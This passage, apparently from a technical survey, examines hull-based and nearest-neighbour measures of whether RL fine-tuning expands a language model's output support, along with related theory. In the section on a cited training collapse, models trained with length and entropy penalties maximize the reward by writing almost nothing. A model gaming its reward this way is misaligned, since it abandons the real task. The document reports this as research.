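where $V_{N+1}$ is the number of vertices. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples*, attribute this identity to the statistician Bradley Efron. It holds for any independent samples from one continuous distribution, whatever its shape. It also gives a quick estimate without a control set: if 160 of 1,000 base samples are outside the hull of the rest, about 16% of fresh base samples will be outside as well.

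For a normal distribution there is an exact formula, which Balestriero and colleagues quote. With 1,000 samples, it gives these values:

| Dimensions | Fresh samples outside the hull |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 8 | 52% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | over 99% |

A result such as "70% of the fine-tuned samples lie outside the base model's hull" means very little without the dimension of the latent space. It would be striking in three dimensions, but in ten, about the same share of samples from an unchanged model would lie outside the hull.

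Adding samples makes the hull more likely to contain a new point, but the improvement is slow in high dimensions. Bárány and Füredi (1988) proved that if fewer than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points are drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball, then as $d$ grows it becomes practically certain that every point is a vertex of their convex hull. By Efron's identity, a new point is then practically certain to fall outside the hull. The threshold is about 670,000 points in 50 dimensions and $10^{13}$ in 100.

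The theorem's threshold can't be used to choose a sample size, although Balestriero and colleagues also present it as a guarantee that new points almost surely fall inside the hull once the sample exceeds it. In 20 dimensions the threshold is only 51 points, and the table shows that even 1,000 are far too few for a normal distribution. According to Zhao and colleagues, the number of samples from a normal distribution needed for new points to fall reliably inside the hull grows faster than $c^d$ for any constant $c$.

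Real embeddings behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took features from a ResNet-18, an image classifier, and computed the share of test images inside the hull of the training images. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features at random:

| Images | Training set | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
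| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, represented CIFAR-10 images by all 64 features in a late layer of a ResNet trained on that dataset. Every test image was outside the convex hull of the training images, although the two sets contain the same kinds of photograph. In low-dimensional engineering data on heat transfer, *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) found only 151 of 2,458 test points (6%) outside the training hull.

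This can matter even when real data varies in only a few ways, because the effect depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Points on a circle vary in only one way, yet a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the others. The same is true of a sphere in any number of dimensions. Many text encoders scale their vectors to length one, which puts every output on a sphere, so in the full space each new text is outside the hull unless its vector exactly matches an old one.

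A similar problem arises when the vectors have more dimensions than there are samples. The samples then lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and Barbiero and colleagues note that a new point almost never falls in it. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 texts per set and vectors of length 1,536. The hull of 1,000 such vectors could contain practically no new text, real or generated.

With about 1,000 samples per hull, three to five components are a sensible choice, and anything above eight is hard to use. Balestriero and colleagues quote a bound on how many dimensions suffice to preserve the distances between points, which is about 1,600 for 1,000 points and an error of 20%. A hull test in four dimensions loses most of the information about distances, so it can detect very little beyond a large shift in the main directions of variation.

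Another approach is to keep more dimensions and measure how far outside the hull each point is. Yousefzadeh finds the weights that bring the weighted average as close as possible to the point, and uses the remaining distance. The CIFAR-10 test images were moderately far from the hull. In pixel space, the farthest was about 3,500 units away, and the hull's diameter is 13,621.

One can set a cutoff for this distance, as for a cross-entropy score, so that 99% of control samples stay below it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes a related remedy, which enlarges the hull by a margin. Both methods depend on how the axes are scaled, unlike a plain test of whether a sample lies inside the hull.

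### Gaps, outliers and sample size

If the base model's samples form two clusters, their convex hull includes the empty space between them, and a fine-tuned model whose outputs all fall in this gap will appear to have added nothing. This is the main way the test misses expansion in two or three dimensions, where the control share is low.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting responses between clusters as expansion. It compares human and AI responses on three tasks, including thinking of unusual uses for a brick. Typical answers cluster around building things and weighing things down. Stacking bricks to play "extreme Jenga" falls between the clusters, while grinding a brick up to make dye is far from both. A hull test would probably detect the dye response but miss the Jenga one. The paper's score averages how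 isolated a response is from dense clusters and how weakly it belongs to any single cluster.

They also controlled for sample size. In each of 1,000 draws, they pooled 120 human and 120 AI responses and scored them in the original embedding space. They used two-dimensional pictures only as illustrations. The human responses scored 0.99 to 1.30 standard deviations higher, depending on the task.

Another way to deal with gaps is to group the base samples into clusters and build a hull for each. *Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis* (2024) does this for a single model's responses to a prompt and uses the area of the hulls as a sign of the model's uncertainty. In a comparison of two models, a sample would count as outside only if it were outside every cluster's hull. But each hull would contain fewer samples, which raises the control share, and the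 result would depend on the clustering. Neighbourhood measures, the subject of the next section, deal with gaps more directly.

Outliers have the opposite effect. Suppose the base and fine-tuned samples fill the same square with sides of length 1, so coverage is 100%. Now add one garbled base output at a distance of 20 above the square. The base hull gains a triangle with an area of 10, and coverage falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The outlier also makes the forward test more lenient, since anything in the triangle now counts as inside.

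One can trim the most extreme 1% or 5% of the samples before building each hull. The rule has to be the same for both models and should apply only to the samples that define a hull, not to those being tested. Trimming leaves more of the control samples outside the hull, so the control has to be recomputed. It can also discard rare but genuine outputs, which are often the interesting ones. It is best to report the result with and without trimming and to read the outputs that account for the difference.

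Hulls also grow as samples are added. In one dimension, the hull of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 5.0 units long on average, and the hull of 1,000 draws is 6.5. With eight independent coordinates, this difference alone would make the bounding box nearly eight times as large. If one model has more samples than the other, it will appear to have the larger support, so both hulls should use the same number of samples. Hull coverage also needs its own control, which splits the base samples in half and measures how much of the first half's hull the second half covers.

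Even when samples are the same size, coverage mostly reflects extreme outputs. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2019) compared five random generators of small networks with the complete set of 274,668 networks that have nine nodes. Each network was a point in eight dimensions, whose coordinates were properties such as density and diameter. Each generator produced a sample 1% the size of the full set.

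The generator whose output best matched the distribution, by two different measures, covered only 0.81% of the full hull's volume. Two others matched the distribution less well but covered 12% and 15%, because they more often produced extreme networks, such as very sparse ones. Small samples account for part of the shortfall in every case. Low hull coverage after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the model has stopped producing extreme samples. The share of base samples outside the fine-tuned hull is a better guide to how much of the base model's usual output has disappeared.

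The 1,000 tests in each comparison aren't independent, since they all use the same hull. An unlucky split can shift the control and fine-tuned shares together. Repeating the random split 20 or more times shows how much the difference between the shares varies. If several outputs come from the same prompt, they should all go into the same half.

### How the encoder affects the result

The encoder determines which differences between outputs can appear as distances. This is a serious problem for mathematical reasoning. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examined whether common diversity measures reflect differences in approach to a problem. Distances between embeddings did not reliably do so beyond coarse surface differences for any of the four encoders the paper tried, two general-purpose and two built for code.

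A hull test on such embeddings could give both false positives and false negatives for expansion. Samples may move outside the hull because fine-tuning changed the model's tone or layout, even though the mathematics is the same. They may also stay inside when the model discovers a new proof technique but writes it up in the usual style.

Training the encoder further can also rearrange the space. *ChEmbed* (2025) fine-tuned a text encoder for chemistry and encoded the same passages before and after. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Its average fell from 0.570 to 0.030 between passages from chemistry papers, and from 0.517 to 0.163 between encyclopedia passages.

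Both models' samples must go through the same frozen encoder. If each model encoded its samples with its own hidden layers, the hulls would differ even when the two models produced identical text, because fine-tuning changes those layers. Using the base model's hidden layers for both sets is acceptable.

Two checks show what a particular encoder can detect. The first is to paraphrase some held-out base samples without changing their content. If many more paraphrases than originals fall outside the hull, the encoder is sensitive to wording. The second is to write outputs that solve the task in a way known to be absent from the base samples. If these fall inside the hull, the test can't detect new ways of solving the task, which is the kind of novelty that matters. For long outputs, the encoder's token limit also needs checking, because some encoders ignore everything after a fixed number of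 tokens, and the test would then compare only the openings of two reasoning traces.

### Hull growth during a training collapse

*Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) tracks the convex hull of a language model's outputs through fine-tuning, but its points represent the model's uncertainty rather than meaning. To get models to finish their answers within 4,096 tokens, Zhang, Cheng and Chu trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters with two rewards that ignore correctness. One penalized the length of an answer, and the other penalized the total entropy of its tokens.

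A model can maximize either reward by writing almost nothing. Training helped at first because more answers finished within the token limit. With the length penalty, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 1.25% to 42.9%. But when training continued, accuracy collapsed. In a supplementary run with a smaller model and a larger token limit, answers shrank from about 11,300 tokens to 8,000 with no loss of accuracy, then to five tokens with zero accuracy.

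Every five training steps, the researchers sampled eight answers to each AIME problem and turned each answer into a point:

1. For each combination of a problem and a token, they recorded the token's average entropy at every checkpoint where it appeared. This gives a curve over the course of training.
2. They grouped the curves by shape into two or three clusters. With three clusters, the groups had low, middle and high entropy. The low group contained mostly arithmetic and formatting, and the high group contained words such as "maybe" and "perhaps".
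3. An answer's coordinates are the mean entropies of its tokens in each group, with 0 for a group that doesn't appear.

They then built the hull of all answers from the start of training up to the current step, and measured how quickly its area or volume $V$ grew:

$$R(t) = \frac{V(t) - V(t-5)}{5}$$

This study uses only two or three coordinates, so it avoids the problem of dimension. The hull also reflects how the coordinates vary together, which separate ranges do not. For example, four points at the corners of a unit square have the same range on each axis as four points split between two opposite corners, but the first set has a hull with an area of 1 and the second has a hull with an area of 0.

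In most runs, the hull's growth rate surged at the same checkpoint as the sharp drop in accuracy, and in the rest it surged later. The measure therefore gives no early warning of a collapse. Models that were better at mathematics before training generally collapsed later and had smaller surges. When the same models were trained with a reward for correct answers, the hull grew more slowly.

At the peak of the surge, a median of 47.1% of the new answers were outside the hull of all earlier ones, so a few strange answers did not cause it. The study reports no control with an unchanged model, but Efron's identity suggests that, with 1,000 normally distributed points, about 1% of fresh samples would be outside the hull in two dimensions and 4% in three. That share falls as points are added, and by the middle of training the hull contained several thousand answers. The answers aren't normally distributed,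 and there are eight for each problem, but neither fact could plausibly raise a few percent to 47%.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the peak's timing depended on outliers or on their choice of samples. They tested 16 combinations of four models, two rewards, and either two or three clusters. Removing the most extreme 5% or 10% of answers left the peak at the same step in 14 of the 16 and within five steps in the other two. When they repeatedly used a random half of the answers, at least 99% of the peaks in every case stayed within ten steps of the original.

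Counting a missing group as 0 could stretch the hull artificially, because a collapsing model writes very short answers, which may lack a whole group of tokens and so land on an axis. When the researchers kept only answers that contained every group, the peaks moved by at most ten steps. For one Qwen3-8B run, the growth also persisted among answers of similar length.

The hull can't shrink when a model's support does, because it accumulates all earlier answers. A model that loses most of its variety just stops adding to it. This happened after the collapse, when the answers had become degenerate and the growth rate fell again. The clusters were also fitted separately for each run, so the sizes of surges aren't directly comparable between models.

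Still, the study shows a clear case of a model leaving the region of its earlier outputs because it was breaking down. A forward hull test at that moment would have shown a large expansion. The results of Moon and colleagues also suggest, less starkly, that expansion does not always indicate better output. Human responses that expanded the range of ideas more also received higher creativity scores, with standardized slopes of 0.45 to 0.67. Among AI responses, the slopes were between −0.11 and 0.11.

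The outputs outside the hull therefore need further checking before anyone calls them an expansion. If there is a verifier, researchers should report the share of these outputs that pass it alongside the share of all outputs that fall outside the hull. If there isn't, people should read a random sample of them alongside control samples that also fell outside, without knowing which model produced each one. For language models, it also helps to measure cross-entropy under the base model, since this test and the hull test can give different results for the same output, as a later numerical example shows.

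## Measuring coverage with nearest neighbours

A convex hull fills the gaps between clusters. To leave those gaps empty, one can draw a ball around each base sample, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other base samples. The union of these balls estimates the base model's support. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced this estimate to compare generated images with real ones.

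### Precision, recall, density and coverage

The encoded base samples are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the encoded fine-tuned samples are $y_1, \dots, y_M$. $B(x_i)$ is the ball around $x_i$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest base sample, and $B(y_j)$ is the ball around $y_j$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest fine-tuned sample. Precision and recall come from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) added density and coverage.

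| Quantity | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[y_j \in \bigcup_i B(x_i)]$ | Expansion, if low |
| Recall | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i \in \bigcup_j B(y_j)]$ | Shrinkage, if low |
| Density | $\frac{1}{kM}\sum_j\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_j \in B(x_i)]$ | Concentration where base samples are dense, if high |
| Coverage | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B(x_i)]$ | Shrinkage, if low |

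These measures usually take real data as the reference, so low precision means unrealistic output. With a base model as the reference, low precision only means output unlike the base model's, which may be better or worse. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) used web text as the reference and found that chat models had higher precision and lower recall than models without chat training. That comparison doesn't measure how much a chat model overlaps with its own base model.

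For example, take $k = 1$, base samples at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9, and fine-tuned samples at 0.5, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 5. Each base sample's nearest neighbour is one unit away, so the base balls cover the ranges from −1 to 3 and from 7 to 10.

- Precision is 4/5 = 0.8, because the fine-tuned sample at 5 is outside every ball. A hull test would miss it, since the base hull runs from 0 to 9.
- Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6, because the balls around 8 and 9 contain no fine-tuned samples.
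- Density is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/5 = 1.6. Four fine-tuned samples are in two balls each, and one is in none.
- Recall is 4/5 = 0.8. The sample at 5 has its nearest neighbour at 1.8, so its ball reaches up to 8.2 and takes in the base sample at 8. Without that ball, recall would be 0.6.

The density of 1.6 doesn't reveal the expansion, because samples that fall in several balls offset the one that falls in none. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) therefore cap each sample's contribution at 1, which gives 0.8 here. They also shrink any ball larger than the median to the median size, then divide the resulting score by the score that the reference samples get among themselves.

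### What an unchanged model scores

An unchanged model doesn't score 1 on all four metrics. Naeem and colleagues drew two sets of samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution and got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. Anyone who expected a precision of 1 would wrongly conclude that about a third of the output was new.

Density averages exactly 1 for an unchanged model. If we rank a new sample among the $N-1$ other base samples by distance from $x_i$, each of the $N$ ranks is equally likely, so the new sample is in the ball around $x_i$ with probability $k/N$. Summing over the $N$ balls and dividing by $k$ gives 1. A single estimate can still be far from this average. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports large errors in density with 10,000 samples or fewer.

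A similar argument gives the expected coverage. A ball around $x_i$ is empty if the $k$ samples nearest to $x_i$, out of the $N-1$ other base samples and the $M$ new ones, are all base samples. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

For large samples of equal size, the expected coverage of an unchanged model is close to $1 - 1/2^k$, or 0.875 for $k = 3$. It depends strongly on the relative sample sizes. With 1,000 base samples and $k = 3$, it is 0.49 if we draw 250 new samples and 0.99 if we draw 4,000. Unequal sample sizes can therefore make support appear to shrink when it hasn't, or hide real shrinkage.

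Precision and recall have no such formula, so they need a control that compares two halves of the base samples, as the hull test does. The comparison with the fine-tuned model should use sets the same size as the control's. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested twelve measures of this kind and found that all of them changed with the sample size, many even at around 10,000 samples.

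### Outliers, small clusters and the choice of k

The sample at 5 raised recall because an isolated point gets a huge ball. If fine-tuning makes a model produce occasional garbage, this effect can hide a loss of ordinary outputs. When Naeem and colleagues added distorted images to a generator's output, recall rose by more than 11% on one dataset and 15% on another, while coverage rose by less than 2%. Coverage is more stable here because it uses only the balls around base samples. An outlier among the base samples can still inflate precision and hide expansion.

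A larger $k$ enlarges every ball. In the example, with $k = 2$, the balls around 8 and 9 reach back to 2 because their cluster has only two members. Both balls then contain the sample at 5, and precision and coverage rise to 1, so the metrics no longer detect the expansion or the shrinkage. A cluster needs at least $k+1$ samples to keep its balls from reaching into the next one, so this problem affects rare kinds of output first.

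A small $k$ leaves holes in the estimated support between samples. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose $k = 3$ with 50,000 images. Naeem and colleagues chose $k = 5$ with 10,000, which gives an expected coverage of about 0.97 for an unchanged model. For text, Le Bronnec and colleagues used $k = 4$ with 4,000 samples, after finding that the results levelled off at around 3,000. It's best to report results for several values of $k$, each with its own control.

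Changes in probability can also look like changes in support. By definition, precision and recall depend only on which outputs are possible, but *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) found that their nearest-neighbour estimates also depend on how often each kind of output occurs. In one test by Naeem and colleagues, a model's samples began in ten clusters and gradually shifted into one. Coverage fell steadily, while recall barely changed until that cluster held 90% of the samples. They count this against recall, but the model still produced all ten clusters until the very end, so the steady fall in coverage is more misleading for a question about support.

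### Why precision and recall disagree in high dimensions

In high dimensions, two models that have moved equally far from the base model can get opposite scores. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) analyses this using samples on the surface of a sphere.

Suppose the base samples lie on a sphere of radius 1. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras two base samples are about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. Even the nearest neighbour is about this far away, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. The ball around each base sample therefore has a radius of about 1.41, which is larger than the sphere's radius.

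If the fine-tuned samples lie on a sphere of radius $r$ with the same centre, they are about $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ from any base sample, and the balls around them have radius about $r\sqrt{2}$.

| | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between base and fine-tuned samples | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Radius of base balls | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Radius of fine-tuned balls | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| Precision | near 1 | near 0 |
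| Recall | near 0 | near 1 |
| Coverage | near 1 | near 0 |

Neither model shares any output with the base model, and both are 0.1 away from it. Yet precision shows no expansion for the smaller sphere and complete expansion for the larger one. Recall and coverage, which both measure shrinkage, give contradictory results for both spheres.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove limits of this kind as the dimension grows. They treat pairs of samples closer than $\sqrt{2}$ times the radius as rare, but half of all pairs on a sphere are that close. Adding a small margin around this distance fixes the proof, but the result then covers only models that are a fixed fraction of the radius inside or outside the sphere.

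The effect also appears with real images. Photographs washed out by lowering their contrast had higher precision than photographs with normal contrast. The proposed remedy takes the lower of two scores. Symmetric recall is the minimum of recall and coverage, and symmetric precision is the minimum of precision and the share of fine-tuned balls that contain a base sample. On the two spheres, both are correctly near 0.

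The symmetric versions passed Räisä and colleagues' sphere test but failed many others. None of the twelve measures could detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. This is a concern for fine-tuning, which may change one feature of the output and leave the rest alone.

### TopP&R and noisy samples

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *TopP&R*, replace the balls with a density estimate and discard regions where the density is too low to distinguish from noise. The name is short for topological precision and recall. The method works as follows:

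1. Project all vectors at random into 32 dimensions, because density estimates are poor in high dimensions.
2. Place a small smooth bump on each base sample and average the bumps to get a density estimate $\hat p$.
3. Resample the base samples many times with replacement, recompute the density each time, and record its largest difference from $\hat p$ anywhere in the space. The value that a chosen share of these differences, say 90%, stay below is the confidence band $c_q$.
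4. Take the region where $\hat p$ exceeds $c_q$ as the base model's support.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the fine-tuned samples, which gives a density $\hat\pi$ and a band $c_\pi$.

Precision is then the share of fine-tuned samples inside their own estimated support that are also inside the base model's:

$$\text{TopP} = \frac{\sum_j \mathbf{1}[\hat p(y_j) > c_q \text{ and } \hat\pi(y_j) > c_\pi]}{\sum_j \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(y_j) > c_\pi]}$$

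Recall swaps the roles. An isolated sample adds only one bump, which usually stays below the band, so it can't create a large false region as it can with balls. Kim and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as samples are added, even if arbitrary points replace about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ samples (100 out of 10,000, for example). In a test with two well-separated distributions, the scores stayed fairly stable until noise made up 15% of the data.

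This robustness can hide expansion. If a fine-tuned model produces a new kind of solution five times in 2,000 samples, the method may discard all five as noise. Precision then stays at 1, because the five samples are left out of both its numerator and its denominator. Reading the discarded samples would show whether they include rare new outputs. The method can also be slow. When Räisä and colleagues compared 1,000 two-dimensional samples from each of two distributions on a laptop, the original program had not finished after 30 minutes, while precision, recall, density and coverage together took under 0.1 seconds.

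### Heuristic profiles of mathematical solutions

*SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song et al., 2026) applied density and coverage to base models and their RLVR-trained versions. Its features describe how a model approaches a problem rather than how it words the answer. A language model splits each solution into steps. It then labels each step, except routine calculation, with one or more of eleven families of heuristics from research on mathematics education, such as working backward, splitting into cases or checking the result.

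Each solution becomes a vector of eleven frequencies, one for each family, giving the share of the solution's labels that belong to that family. In the paper's example, a solution to a puzzle about chickens and rabbits introduces symbols, tries a few cases, with a comment that this will take too long, and then uses elimination. It has four labels, each from a different family, so four entries are 0.25 and the other seven are 0.

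They used only correct solutions to 115 competition problems and to two altered versions of each. The base model's solutions were the reference, with $k = 3$ and cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The last column below is the expected coverage of an unchanged model, calculated from Naeem and colleagues' formula and the study's sample sizes.

| Base model | Compared model | Density | Coverage | Expected if unchanged |
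|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Think-RL-Zero | 1.250 | 0.707 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | 1.219 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | 1.511 | 0.888 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | DeepSeek-Math-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | 1.525 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base (unrelated) | 0.594 | 0.348 | 0.765 |

The Olmo model's solutions reach 70.7% of the base model's neighbourhoods, but each solution lies in 3.75 of them on average, whereas an unchanged model's would lie in 3. Song and colleagues interpret this to mean that the solutions are concentrated in part of the base model's range. The result doesn't depend on setting $k = 3$. At $k = 10$, coverage is 89.7%, while an unchanged model's would be 99.9%.

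They see the other three pairs as broadly consistent with the same tendency. The last column gives little support for shrinkage in those pairs, because coverage is within two points of the expected value for both Qwen pairs and above it for DeepSeek-Math.

The expected values are probably somewhat too low, because the formula assumes that no two distances are equal. Short solutions have few labels, so many of their vectors are identical, and the study counts points on a ball's edge as inside. This can raise both density and coverage even without any training. It may partly explain the high density of the Qwen2.5 pair, since most of the trained model's solutions in that pair have five steps or fewer. Running the base model again would show how large the effect is. The mix of problems can also differ within a pair, because each model contributes more solutions for the problems it solves more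 often.

A density of 1.25 also doesn't rule out expansion. If a fifth of the Olmo model's solutions were outside every base ball, the others would only need to be in 4.7 balls on average to give the same density. The study doesn't report precision, which would show whether any solutions were outside every ball.

The choice of features limits what the study can find. A solution with a new idea still gets labels from the same eleven families, so it can only look new if it mixes them in unusual proportions. The vectors also leave out the order of the steps, the length of the solution and the theorems it uses. Two proofs that each introduce one auxiliary object and check one result have the same vector, even if the base model would never produce one of those objects. Some of the measured overlap between a base model and its trained version therefore comes from the features themselves, although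 the low scores for the unrelated pair show that the features can distinguish between models.

The labels contain errors too. When compared with human labels for 1,598 steps, the default labelling model scored 70% on F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels. In a different analysis, Song and colleagues found that a second labelling model led to the same conclusion, but they didn't use it to repeat the density and coverage comparison.

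## What reward-based fine-tuning can do to the support in theory

If training reached the exact optimum of the RLVR objective for each question separately, the fine-tuned model would never solve a question less often than its base model. It could also start solving questions that the base model almost never solves. In practice, fine-tuned models solve some questions less often than their base models do, and they fail to learn some of the questions that the base models almost never solve.

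### The ideal update

For a single question, the objective is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Let $c$ be the total probability that the base model $q$ gives to correct answers, and define a reweighted ("tilted") version of the base model:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 - c + e^{\beta}c$$

Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$ and rearranging gives

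$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\right)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

This update multiplies every correct completion by the same factor, $e^\beta/Z$, and every wrong one by $1/Z$. The total probability of a correct answer becomes

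$$c' = \frac{e^{\beta}c}{1 - c + e^{\beta}c}$$

Suppose the base model solves a question with probability 0.00001 and $\beta$ is 10. Each correct completion becomes about 18,000 times more probable, and the success rate rises to 0.18. At a threshold of 0.001, the question moves from far outside the accessible-question set to well inside it. With 1,024 samples from each model, the question would almost certainly count as expansion. Yet the exact support is unchanged, because multiplying by a positive number can't turn a zero probability into a non-zero one, or the reverse.

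Wu and colleagues point out that pass@k can't fall under this update for any $k$. The success rate $s$ never falls, and $1-(1-s)^k$ never decreases as $s$ grows. At any threshold, the fine-tuned model can solve every question that the base model could. The correct solutions also keep their relative probabilities. If the base model used coordinates twice as often as similar triangles in its correct solutions, the fine-tuned model would too.

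The ideal update is the optimum, which training may not reach. With $\beta = 100$, it would raise a success rate of $10^{-40}$ to 0.9996. If training always reached the optimum, weakening the penalty would be enough to teach a model to solve almost anything.

### How the theory of the "invisible leash" changed

The first version of *The Invisible Leash*, from July 2025, claimed that RLVR can't take a model outside its base model's support and always lowers entropy. The October 2026 version drops both claims.

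The proof is by induction on the training updates. Training starts from the base model, so if that model gives an output zero probability, training never samples it. The output therefore never earns a reward, and its probability stays at zero. The same argument applies to every later update, so the fine-tuned model's support stays within the base model's.

This theorem holds trivially for a softmax model, because such a model gives every finite output a nonzero probability. Its corollary, that the limit of the fine-tuned model's pass@k as $k$ grows can't exceed the base model's, is also trivial, because both limits are 1 for any question with a correct answer.

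Another theorem covered outputs that are improbable but not impossible. It showed that, without added exploration, an output's probability after one update is at most $e^\beta(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta})$, where $\tau$ is an upper bound on the output's probability under the base model and $\delta$ is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model before the update. With $\beta = 10$, this limit exceeds 1 once $\delta$ is above about a billionth of a nat, so in practice it places no restriction on the output's probability.

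The claim about entropy was wrong. Its proof used the equation $H(\pi) = H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$, but the first term should be the cross-entropy. The current version's counterexample is the two-output case described earlier. With $\beta = \ln 9$, the ideal update turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5) and raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. The KL divergence is 0.511 nats, so the faulty equation would give an entropy of −0.186 nats, which is impossible for a discrete distribution.

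In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues also argued that reweighting could make rare correct solutions less likely and so reduce pass@k at large $k$. The ideal update can't do this either, since it multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. By January 2026, they had changed the subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin". Their counts of gained and lost questions don't depend on any of these theorems.

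### Where measured losses can come from

The ideal update can't lower pass@k, so the measured drops must come either from the measurement or from differences between real training and the ideal.

Finite samples explain some of ProRL's apparent losses, but Chen Yang's counts also include a loss far too large to be chance.

A more important cause is probably that all questions share the same parameters. The ideal update treats each question separately, but a gradient step on one question changes the model's answers to all of them. The model receives no rewards for benchmark questions outside the training data, so any real gain or loss on them must come through the shared parameters.

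Suppose a model can't distinguish questions that need method A from questions that need method B, so it uses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 on every question. Only A works on 95% of the questions, and only B works on the other 5%. Training on rewards favours A and raises its probability to 0.9999. Average pass@1 rises from 86% to 95%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 95%, because the model now rarely uses B.

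Chen Yang's results fit this explanation. Of the two AIME problems that the base model solved equally often, ProRL solved one most of the time and never solved the other. Under the ideal update, two questions with the same success rate before training would also have the same success rate after it.

Training can also pile probability onto one correct solution. Suppose each answer has its own logit and there is no KL penalty. The gradient then raises the logit of a correct answer in proportion to the answer's current probability, so common solutions gain faster than rare ones. For two correct answers with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and a total success rate $J$,

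$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{a}{b} = (a-b)(1-J)$$

If two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a single wrong answer has 0.7, the correct answers reach about 0.925 and 0.065 by the time the success rate is 99%. The ideal update would have kept their two-to-one ratio, giving 0.66 and 0.33. A KL penalty would eventually restore that ratio, but many recipes omit it.

With this kind of concentration, the model loses some of its solutions to a question but can still answer it. In the example, pass@k rises at every $k$ although one of the two solutions becomes rarer. The model can become unable to answer a question only if training also makes the favoured method more likely, through the shared parameters, on questions where that method fails.

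The evidence for it is also less direct than it may seem. Wu and colleagues tested five RLVR models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that the entropy of final answers fell in all 25 comparisons. Most of these problems have only one correct final answer, so the entropy can fall because the model is right more often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over eight wrong ones. If the ideal update raises its success rate to 50%, the entropy falls from 2.16 to 1.73 nats without losing any correct solution. The low coverage of the Olmo model's heuristic profiles is better evidence, because that study compared only correct solutions.

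### When every sampled answer fails

Expansion faces a different obstacle. GRPO, which ProRL and many other RLVR models use, draws a group of $G$ answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage, its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If one answer in 16 passes, it has an advantage of 15/16 and each of the others has an advantage of −1/16. If none passes, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no gradient. As *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes, only the KL term then affects training on that question, and it pulls the model back towards its base.

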